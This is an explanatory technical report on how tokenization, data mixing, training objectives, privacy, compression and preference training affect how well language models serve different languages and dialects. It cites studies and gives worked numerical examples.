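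Foroutan and colleagues checked whether the new tokenizers harmed accuracy by training models with 3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and testing them in 22 languages. With a hybrid tokenizer, which makes half its merges by the ordinary rule and half by the new one, average scores rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly within the margin of error. This makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely but is weak evidence of a benefit. The models were small, and in some languages they scored close to chance. In Bengali, the model with ordinary BPE scored 24.95%, while guessing would score 25%. The researchers also tested accuracy only with hybrid versions, whose Gini coefficients were 0.015 and 0.019, and not with the most equal tokenizer.

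The method needs parallel text to identify the worst-served language. A version that uses preset targets instead of parallel text reduced the Gini coefficient only to 0.040. The method can also protect only the language varieties on its list. If a developer labels all German text "German", the method will not count Bavarian as a separate language, however many tokens Bavarian text needs. Because the tokenizer still cannot merge across spaces, further merges eventually do little for some languages.

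### Models that read bytes

Developers can avoid a learned vocabulary by having the model read bytes. This removes the competition for merges, but inequality remains because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses different numbers of bytes for characters in different scripts. Arnett and colleagues cite figures showing that Burmese needs 3.51 times as many bytes as English for the same content, and Shan 3.94 times as many. The ratio for Shan is much lower than the 19 of GPT-3's tokenizer, but still far from parity. Part of the drop occurs because English text becomes several times longer when the model reads every letter separately.

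Researchers have tried several ways to reduce these differences. MAGNET, a 2024 method, reads bytes and uses a separate component for each script to group them into larger units, which made the number of units more equal across languages. A 2025 encoding gives every character the same number of units, but translations with more characters still need more units. Other recent models group bytes by how hard the next byte is to predict. Foroutan and colleagues point out that nobody had studied how equally this approach treats languages, so developers who adopt it should count the groups per translated sentence and compare languages themselves.

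### Whether fewer tokens mean better answers

A lower tokenization premium reduces cost and delay and leaves more room in the context window. The evidence that it improves answers is mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models in 16 African languages and found that accuracy tended to be lower where words broke into more tokens. Each additional token per word was associated with a drop of up to 18.5 percentage points, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of comparisons.

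Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between tokenization premium and accuracy for GPT-4o across 15 languages. Wolof had a low premium of 1.52 and an average accuracy of 37%, while Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and an accuracy of 59%. Somide attributes Wolof's lower accuracy to scarcer training data. This is plausible, but with only 15 languages, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Somide also concludes that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of accuracy, but a comparison of languages within one model does not show this.

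Languages differ in too many other ways for such comparisons to isolate the tokenizer's effect. The experiment by Foroutan and colleagues is more informative because they changed the tokenizer but kept the training text the same. They found no clear change in accuracy. For now, the main reasons to equalise compression are cost, speed and context. These matter to the service, but a developer who equalises them still has to test the answers.

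### Names that are also ordinary words

Fewer tokens may even make recognition harder for some tasks. Naous and Xu's comparison of Arabic and English passages showed that frequency alone could not explain models' weaker performance on Arab culture, and they also examined the tokenizer. Their test, CAMeL-2, contains 58,086 items in both languages, more than half of them places. The rest are names, foods, drinks, authors, sports clubs and places of worship. The test also includes 367 passages into which the items can be inserted.

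In Arabic, Llama 3.3 correctly picked out 63.4% of Arab women's names and 77.4% of Western ones. In English, it found over 99% of both. But the model did slightly better in Arabic on Arab drinks and authors than on Western ones. An older model, XLM-R, scored 27 points lower on Arab places than on Western ones.

Naous and Xu then looked at the 100 most frequent place names in each country and used a dictionary to identify those that are also ordinary Arabic words, such as one that means "proposed". Even models with around 70 billion parameters recognised only about 70% of the Arab places with a second meaning, while most models recognised nearly 90% of the others. Accuracy fell as the share of such names in a country rose, and was highest for the Comoros, where most place names come from Comorian. Arabic has no capital letters to mark names as English does. Western names written in Arabic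 letters seldom have a second meaning, although "Yvonne" can look the same as "iPhone".

Other languages written in Arabic script add to the confusion. The name of one Moroccan town, for example, is also the Farsi word for "weight", and a multilingual model learns from both Arabic and Farsi. In general, models did worse on Arab places and foods that appeared more often in text in Farsi, Urdu and related languages.

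BPE and similar methods turn frequent words into single tokens, whatever they mean. If a place name is also an ordinary word, a model therefore starts with the same list of numbers for both and has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart. Naous and Xu found that models were worst at recognising place names that formed a single token, especially if that token was also an ordinary word. They did better when the tokenizer split the name into several pieces. In the *Camellia* test of cultural preference, by contrast, splitting a name tended to lower its score.

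A larger Arabic vocabulary keeps more words whole. On single-token names, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and models with very large ones were less accurate. The drop was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. But these models also differ in size, design and training text, so the comparison cannot show that vocabulary size caused the drop. A developer could test this by training otherwise identical models with Arabic vocabularies of different sizes.

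If the explanation is right, a tokenizer that lowers the Arabic premium could make the agent cheaper for Arabic speakers but worse at recognising the towns they come from. Before adopting one, the developer should test it on names with and without a second meaning. Returning to a smaller vocabulary would raise costs for every Arabic user, so it may be better to keep the larger one and give the model more training examples where the context shows which meaning applies.

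### Routing other languages through English

A developer can translate a user's Arabic message into English, have the model answer in English and translate the answer back, instead of improving how the model represents Arabic. Translation systems have long used English as an intermediate step to save work. Google Translate offered 133 languages in early 2024, which form 8,778 possible pairs, but only 132 of those pairs include English.

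Translating through English loses information whenever English lacks a distinction that the other two languages make. Bella and colleagues give the example of a French speaker who writes that her *cousine*, a female cousin, married a tall man. French and Italian both mark the cousin's sex, but English does not, and a translation into Italian by way of English made the cousin male. A better Italian component cannot correct this, because the cousin's sex was already lost in the translation into English.

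Naous and Xu found that models recognised Arab names far better in English, but this does not show that routing messages through automatic English translation would help. People had prepared the English versions of the passages, so the name of a dish was already written as a name when the model read it. An automatic translator would start from the Arabic and might render the dish *makloube* as "flipped", in which case routing would only move the mistake to an earlier component. Developers should compare both designs on users' original messages, including messages that depend on distinctions English does not make.

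A multilingual model without a translator could still rely on English internally if English dominated its training, even if its output in other languages is fluent. Developers can look for signs of this by testing distinctions that English words often don't make. For example, they can tell the agent about someone's elder brother in Hungarian, which has a separate word for one, and later ask who was born first. A wrong answer would show that the model had lost the distinction, but not whether English was the reason.

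### Recording what a language has no word for

Word databases can keep such distinctions explicit. The Universal Knowledge Core, built by Bella and colleagues, separates a shared layer of concepts from the vocabulary of each language. It links *mchele* to the concept of uncooked rice and records that this is a kind of rice. It also records that Swahili has no single word for rice in general. This entry, called a gap, differs from a blank, which may only mean that nobody has added the word yet. Concepts specific to one culture can stay in the section for that culture's language, connected to the shared layer by a broader concept.

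A translation program could use a gap as a warning that it needs a phrase or more information. If a user writes "my brother" in English and the target language distinguishes elder from younger brothers, the program could ask which one the user means. Bella and colleagues measured which relationships the database can represent, but did not test whether using the database improves an agent's answers.

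In early 2024, the database held about 1.9 million words from more than 2,100 languages and about 39,000 gaps. More than 38,000 of those gaps came from a single project on words for relatives, which expanded that area from a few dozen concepts to over 250. The database was therefore much more useful for conversations about relatives than for those about food or illness, though work on food and colour terms had begun.

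Bella and colleagues fill the database through LiveLanguage, an initiative in which a local institution decides each project's purpose, the language varieties and subjects it covers, and who takes part. For example, a project to teach minority languages to children in the Italian Alps would start with everyday vocabulary in languages such as Ladin or Cimbrian, linked to German or Italian, and would recruit teachers and students who know them. A project to preserve local cooking would need different words and different experts. The researchers provide software and advice, while the community owns the results, can use them in its own applications, and chooses whether to share them with the global database. Earlier projects have expanded the vocabularies of Scottish Gaelic, Mongolian and languages of India.

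## Setting the language mix, the training objective and compression

Once developers have chosen the text and the tokenizer, they set the optimisation parameters, which determine how much each language counts in training. Pretraining reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. As *RobustDebias* (2026) explains, developers of large language models generally minimise the average loss over all the training data. If p is a language's share of the training tokens and L is the model's loss on that language, then

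average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens in a large language, 100 billion in a middle-sized one and 1 billion in a small one, and trains on them in proportion to their size. Two versions of the model have these losses:

| | Large language | Middle language | Small language | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.02 |
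| Version B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.11 |

Version B is much better in the small language and slightly worse in the large one. Training still favours version A, because a change in the large language's loss counts 1,000 times as much as the same change in the small one's. If each language counted equally, version B would be better, with an average loss of 2.43 against 2.73 for version A. The large language dominates in the same way when a developer picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its average loss.

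### Choosing each language's share

The simplest remedy is to train on the small language more often than its size would suggest. Most developers of multilingual models have used a rule that raises the size of each corpus, n, to a power α between 0 and 1:

share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + n₃^α + …)

At α = 1 the shares are proportional to size, and at α = 0 they are equal. For the three corpora above and α = 0.3, the powers are about 7.94, 3.98 and 1, which add up to 12.92, so the small language gets 1/12.92, or about 8%. With a training budget of 1,000 billion tokens, the rule gives:

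| α | Large language | Middle language | Small language | Passes through the small corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 17% | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 31% | 8% | 77 |

Researchers often call this temperature sampling and report the temperature τ = 1/α, which is unrelated to the temperature that controls how random an agent's answers are.

Real corpora can be even more uneven. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) calculated that proportional sampling would have made English 94.3% of a mix meant for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba in mC4, a multilingual web corpus. The multilingual model mT5 was trained with an α of 0.3. Over a trillion training tokens, that setting repeats the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times.

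So much repetition makes a model memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything else in the language, which is known as overfitting. It also increases the risk that the model will reproduce private details. When Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes with α = 0.3, they saw no obvious overfitting on Yoruba in the smallest, a little in the next and a lot in the largest. A developer who chooses α by testing small models may therefore not notice the problem until the full-size model is trained.

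Their alternative, UniMax, divides the budget as equally as possible but limits the number of passes through any corpus. It starts with the smallest corpus. With a limit of four passes, the example works out as follows:

1. An equal share for the small language would be 333 billion tokens, but four passes provide only 4 billion, so it gets 4 billion.
2. Half of the remaining 996 billion would be 498 billion, but four passes through the middle corpus provide only 400 billion, so it gets 400 billion.
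3. The large language gets the remaining 596 billion.

With α = 0.3, the split would have been about 615, 308 and 77 billion. The cap therefore mostly benefits the middle language, while the small language's share falls from 8% to 0.4%.

In tests on questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages, UniMax scored higher on average than either α = 1 or α = 0.3 at every model size. Proportional sampling devoted almost 48% of training to English and UniMax only 1%, yet the English scores differed by only about 1%. But the overall gains were small. In a longer run with one model size, UniMax averaged 83.1, compared with 82.8 for α = 0.3 and 81.2 for α = 1. Caps of one, five and ten passes gave similar averages of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8.

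A different team got less encouraging results. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for twelve languages, built with a special focus on Russian. In preliminary tests on Wikipedia text, the team measured perplexity (lower is better):

| Sampling | English | Russian | Arabic | Smallest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.17 | 3.86 |
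| α = 0.7 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.05 | 3.55 |
| α = 0.3 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.88 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, six passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.15 | 3.87 |

UniMax was worse than proportional sampling in six of the seven languages tested. The team kept proportional sampling because it cared most about English and Russian. But α = 0.7 would have reduced perplexity in the smallest language by 8% and increased it by only 1% in English and 3% in Russian, which seems worthwhile for a developer who has promised to serve all the languages. The developer has to decide which languages' users should get worse performance, because the tests only measure how each setting affects each language.

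All these rules start from the amount of text in each language, which is a poor guide to need. Shares based on the number of Wikipedia articles would be almost equal for Breton and Swahili, although Swahili has about 400 times as many speakers. Chung and colleagues suggest that future methods might also give weight to the number of speakers.

Languages with equal shares of tokens don't have equal shares of content, because token premiums differ between languages. Chung and colleagues count characters instead, but this is also biased, because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter. Developers could use the premiums they have already measured to compare corpora by the number of English tokens their content would need.

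### How often a small corpus can repeat

The popular limit of four passes comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to four passes through a corpus were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. That study repeated the whole training set, whereas in a multilingual mix only the text in small languages repeats while the model continues to see new text in the large ones.

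Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, examined this case in more than 2,000 training runs. They mixed a limited amount of German, French or Swahili with practically unlimited English. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20 in the German tests, and the other languages gave consistent results. They describe the declining value of repetition with a formula. If r is the number of passes and r₁ a constant estimated from the experiments, then r passes are worth as much as

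1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

passes through new text. If r₁ were 15, for example, four passes would be worth 3.7, twenty would be worth 11.8, and 77 would be worth 15.9. The last 57 passes would add little, and in the experiments too many passes eventually made predictions worse.

With a cap of 20 passes instead of four, UniMax would split the example into 490, 490 and 20 billion tokens, giving the small language five times as much training. But these experiments used models with at most 805 million parameters. Larger models overfitted sooner and did best with fewer passes, although they still predicted the scarce language better than smaller models did. A developer of a much larger model should therefore test several caps and track the loss on unseen text in each small language.

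Relaxing the quality filters may also help. In a test on English web text, Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of pages by quality score with the larger group between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion training tokens, the larger group gave a lower loss (2.33 against 2.80) because the model had repeated the smaller set so often. For a language with little text, a strict quality filter can therefore do harm even if its scores are accurate.

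### Many languages in one model

Giving a language a larger share of the training data does not guarantee that the model will perform well in it, because all the languages share the same parameters. When developers add languages to a model of fixed size, its performance in the existing ones can fall, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Training on one language can also improve performance in another, especially if the two share vocabulary or a script, so developers have to measure the net effect.

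Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, did this with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe the loss on a language as

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^a + B × K^ψ / D^b

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language concerned. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its corpus were, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. The second term reflects the limited size of the model. Since φ was estimated at 0.11, quadrupling the number of languages increases this term by about 16%. The third term reflects limited data. With ψ estimated at −0.04, the same change reduces this term by about 5%, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others.

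To add languages without increasing the loss, a developer has to train a larger model on more tokens. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or about 3.8 times as much computing. Each language then gets 32% fewer tokens, but training on the other languages makes up for this.

How much training on one language helps another varies widely. Longpre and colleagues scored this effect, with zero meaning no effect and negative scores meaning interference. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but the benefit was often one-sided. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language, so a developer who relies on the average estimate could give Urdu too little text.

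*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea of a curse of multilinguality. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, with English always at 40% of the tokens. When the other languages had shares proportional to their text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With α = 0.3, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on groups of other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The researchers attribute these increases to limited capacity and to the poor quality of much of the text in small languages, which the lower α repeats more often.

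The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new one took up a substantial part of the training. With proportional shares, the languages added last bring very little text and take up very little of the model. The stable loss shows that adding these languages doesn't harm the others, but it doesn't show that the model works well for people who speak the added languages.

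Foroutan and colleagues also varied the amount of English. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40%. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the mix without harming them. Developers therefore have more reason to worry when a language has few tokens than when it has a small share of the mix.

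Changing the order in which languages appear seems to help less. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting with English alone or with four large languages, but the other languages ended with about the same loss as when all languages were mixed from the start. The Gamayun team raised English from 37% to about 70% partway through training. In English, its model caught up with one trained on over 70% English throughout, and it stayed ahead in the other languages. But it had also been trained on more text in those languages, so the order may not explain its lead.

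Developers can also increase the model's capacity to handle many languages. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and the model uses only some of them for each token. This adds capacity with little extra computing per token, though it needs more memory. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, measured how the average loss on twelve languages changed when training expanded to 200 languages. With the same number of tokens per language, the loss rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model but by only 0.014 in a model with 32 experts, an 83% smaller rise. In repeated runs at one model size, the rise was between 66% and 84% smaller.

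They then checked each language separately. When they expanded a 50-language model to 200 languages, using 1.92 times the computing returned the average loss on the original 50 to its old level, but 32 of the 50 were still worse off, offset in the average by gains in the other 18. A model that left none of the 50 worse off used 2.32 times the original computing, about a fifth more than the one that restored the average. The models were small, with under 600 million parameters in use for each token, so the exact multiples may not hold for a commercial agent. But the pattern fits the finding in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) that a model with better overall performance is not necessarily fairer across languages. Developers who expand a model should limit how much worse it may become in any one language.

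### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also build such a concern into the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), …

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers. In the example at the start of this section, group DRO would choose version B, whose highest loss is 3.0, over version A, whose highest loss is 4.0.

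In practice, a program gives each group a weight q and alternates between two steps. It adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, then increases the weights of the groups with the highest losses:

new q = q × e^(ηL), divided by the sum of these values over all groups

The constant η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose three languages start with equal weights and have losses of 2, 3 and 4, and η is 0.1. After one update, the weights are 30%, 33% and 37%. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 9%, 24% and 67% after ten updates, and the third language would have 99% after fifty. Normally, however, its loss falls as its weight rises, so the weights shift again.

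Group DRO fails if a language has a high loss for reasons that training cannot change. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found this problem in speech recognition, where longer recordings tend to produce higher losses. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the best-recognised languages. To correct this, they compared losses over equal amounts of audio and made each group's weight grow more slowly the larger it already was. With a typical setting, the weights in the example above would settle at about 19%, 33% and 48%. Across five sets of languages, their method reduced the error rate of the worst language by up to 47.1% and the average error rate by up to 32.9%.

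Text has the same problem, since languages differ in how predictable their tokens are. DoReMi (2023) therefore uses excess loss. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DoReMi trains a small model with group DRO and compares its loss on each type of text with that of a reference model. The developer then uses the resulting weights as each type's share of the data for training the full-size model. The choice of reference model matters a great deal, because if it is poor at Swahili, the small model will seem to be doing well enough in Swahili, and the language will get little extra weight.

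*GRAPE*, by Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), prioritises the tasks that have improved least, then looks for the mix of training text that helps them most. It found mixes of widely used languages that improved predictions in eight languages with little text. This is useful when a language has too little text to repeat safely in training. *XDoGE* (2025) criticises rules based only on corpus size because they ignore how similar languages are.

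Group DRO also needs safeguards against memorisation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that a large network could fit its training examples perfectly in every group, which left the method no high training loss to correct. The network still did badly on new examples from some groups. A stronger penalty on large parameter values, or stopping training early, raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. A small language is at particular risk if the model has read its text 77 times. Its training loss may be very low because the model has memorised the text, and group DRO would then reduce the language's weight. Calculating the group weights from text kept out of training would avoid this.

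Average performance may get worse. Version B's average loss over tokens is 0.09 higher than version A's, and a group whose text is mostly noise could take up much of the training without anyone benefiting. A large drop isn't inevitable, since Sagawa and colleagues kept average accuracy high and the speech system improved both average and worst-group results. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes a milder objective, which minimises the average loss of the worst-served fraction of groups. If that fraction were a quarter of 20 languages, the five with the highest losses would count, so one unusual language could not dominate.

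The most serious limitation is that a developer has to say in advance which group each text belongs to. Language labels are fairly easy to get, but dialect labels are much less reliable. Most of the web text labelled as African American English (AAE) in the audit by Deas and colleagues showed no features of the dialect, so extra weight for that group would mostly miss its speakers. A dialect without its own label would get no protection. Groups can also be topics, which Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained models on a mix of restaurant reviews and news and tested them on reviews alone, and their method reduced perplexity by 5.5 points. None of these experiments used dialects as groups, so a developer who tries dialect groups has to measure the benefit.

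### Privacy settings

Some settings that developers choose for unrelated reasons harm minorities. One example is differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's internal numbers to predict that example better. The program shortens, or clips, any gradient above a maximum length, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum.

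Suppose a batch contains 990 messages in a standard variety, which the model already handles fairly well, and ten in a dialect that it handles badly. Each standard message has a gradient of length 1, and each dialect message has a gradient of length 5. Clipping to a maximum length of 1 leaves the standard gradients unchanged but shortens each dialect gradient by 80%. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the clipped gradients add up to a length of 990 for the standard messages and 10 for the dialect messages. Noise with a typical size of 10 hardly affects the first total but can obscure the second.

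Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others in several tasks, including sentiment analysis of tweets with AAE as the underrepresented group. If the original model was already unfair, private training widened the gap. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) aimed to prevent these unequal losses.

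*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested whether private training changes the stereotypes in language models. It found fewer stereotypes when models scored ready-made sentences, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to text generation, question answering or classification. The sentence-scoring result alone therefore does not show that privacy and fairness go together. It also does not measure whether a model still understands a dialect, so accuracy for each group needs a separate test.

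Text in small languages is repeated most often in training, which makes the model more likely to memorise private details about their speakers. The usual protection, adding noise, also reduces accuracy most for these speakers. The developer can first try lowering the cap on repeats, which reduces the risk of memorisation without adding noise.

### Compressing the finished model

Developers often compress a model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning removes internal numbers (parameters) that seem to matter little, and quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, four bits only 16, and three bits only eight. Going from 16 bits to four shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to about 35.

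Both methods can discard what a model has learned about rare cases, because a number in the model that matters only for Yoruba hardly affects average performance on mostly English text. Many quantization programs decide which numbers to store most precisely using a sample called calibration text, which is often in English.

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. Quantization affected the languages differently and occasionally improved results. They cite earlier studies in which pruning and quantization did disproportionate damage to rare features of the data. They also note that places where underserved languages are spoken are often short of computing power, so compressed models may work worst for the people most likely to need them.

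More recent studies mostly find the same pattern, especially in small models. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that languages with the lowest scores before quantization lost the most. French and Japanese translations stayed close to their original quality, while quality dropped sharply for Zulu and Indian languages with little training text. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that a quantized model with 4 billion parameters scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing would score 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Quantization may not be the only cause, because the model may already have been weak in these languages.

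By contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that using English to decide which of Llama 3.3's 70 billion parameters to protect during compression did not put other languages at a disadvantage. Using those languages instead brought no significant gain. A model this large probably has more capacity to spare, and the test scores may miss some of the damage. The paper notes that Marchisio and colleagues, who paid people to judge the answers, saw a marked loss of naturalness in other languages compared with English.

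Developers can repair part of the damage from compression. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) compressed two models to three bits with English calibration text, which raised perplexity most in languages with non-Latin scripts. It then trained a small correction for each language. This reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, but only 36% to 54% in French and Spanish, where the increase had been smaller. In one of the models, a single correction for all the languages worked almost as well on average, but it reversed 3 to 9 percentage points less of the increase in the languages most unlike English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) instead varies the languages in the calibration text, and includes Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba and Hausa in its tests.

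Whichever method they use, developers should repeat the tests for each language and dialect on the compressed model, and have speakers read some of its answers. If results for one group drop much more than for the others, the easiest fix may be to store the model's weights with four or eight bits instead of three. Where users' phones cannot hold the larger file, the developer could run the full model on a server, but some of those users may not have the reliable connection this requires.

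## Collecting human preferences and training the reward model

After pretraining, developers train the agent first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's choices between answers (preference training). A few thousand people can therefore shape what an agent tells millions. Their influence depends on who they are, which answers they see and how the training combines their choices. The usual method can make the agent give the answer the majority prefers almost every time.

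### How a majority taste takes over

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a secular answer, A, with a religious one, B, and 80% choose A. The developer pools the choices and trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

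probability that a rater chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until this probability is as close as possible to the actual share, 0.8. That gives A an advantage of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The scores reflect only how many raters chose B. The gap would be ln 4 whether a fifth of the raters in every community preferred B, or one community that supplied a fifth of all raters preferred it unanimously and nobody else did.

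The developer then trains the agent to earn high scores. Since an agent can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well, the training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved (technically, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent that does best on this objective has

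new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the original model gave A and B equally often, the new odds are 4^(1/β). With β = 1, they are 4 to 1, so the agent gives A in 80% of its replies, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Even small majorities grow:

| Raters who prefer A | Replies with A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
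| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

A β of 0.05 is realistic, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train an agent in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. However, the table shows the result of training to the optimum, and developers usually stop earlier. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the β values that different developers report are hard to compare.

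Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the agent on the choices themselves. DPO has the same β and optimum, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

A developer who looks only at average satisfaction may miss the problem. If users are split like the raters, with 80% wanting A and 20% wanting B, then 68% of them get the kind of answer they want when β = 1 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When β = 0.1, about 80% do, so the lower β looks better, but the share of users wanting B who get it falls from 20% to almost zero. Raising β is a poor remedy because the agent then chooses between the two answers at random, regardless of who is asking.

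### What reward models pick up besides quality

A reward model can also learn to favour features that raters care little about. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features at a time, including length, jargon and vagueness, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The choices differed in 39.4% of cases. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight imbalance may have been enough for the models to treat jargon as a sign of quality. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

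Dialect could also become such a cue if raters mark it down or rarely see it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a newer name for African American English (AAE). They used hand-written rules to convert 1,843 prompts into AAE, along with a better and a worse answer to each. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. Their accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by up to seven, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

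Some of the errors concern safety. One model correctly scored a refusal highest for "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer with a PIN above the refusal for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model favoured a sympathetic reply to a question about where to have a sick dog put down, but favoured a flat refusal when the answers were in AAE. An agent trained on such scores could learn to be less careful with AAE speakers in some conversations and less helpful in others.

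The evidence that reward models mark down the dialect itself is weaker. On the converted texts, all 17 models scored standard English higher, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs with human-written AAE, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither result is conclusive, because the converted texts may contain unnatural spellings that any reader would mark down, and the human-written ones were mostly social media posts, which the models had to score without a prompt.

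Mire and colleagues also found that, after a prompt in AAE, every model scored a standard English answer higher than the same answer in AAE. This would push an agent towards answering in standard English, which many AAE speakers say they want, at least in formal settings. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, since nobody benefits from it. A developer could measure this loss under realistic conditions by converting only the user's message to AAE, since most agents answer in standard English.

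Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the models' reliance on surface features by adding training pairs in which the answer that exaggerated those features was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. They did not try this with dialect, but the method would suit it. A developer could add pairs in which the same answer is marked as better whether the user writes in AAE or standard English, preferably using AAE text written by AAE speakers.

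### Scoring answers from ten cultures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify culturally appropriate answers. Their test, CARB, has 8,576 questions covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, with each culture's questions in its own language. The reward model must pick the culturally appropriate answer from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers produced the wrong answers by giving language models reference material that did not match the culture in question.

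The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, averaged 76.5%, with 83.4% in German, 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic. The models tested tended to score higher and more consistently in languages with more text, but the best model's lower score in English than in German shows that the amount of text does not fully explain the results. Seven of the top ten models were ordinary language models that write out a judgement, rather than models built to output a score. Safety questions were the easiest and questions about values were the hardest.

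CARB is useful mainly because a reward model's score on it predicts how well an agent trained with that model will perform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models and tested each resulting agent on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the agents' results, while scores on a translated general-purpose test explained less than 10%. A developer can therefore discard a poor reward model before training an agent with it.

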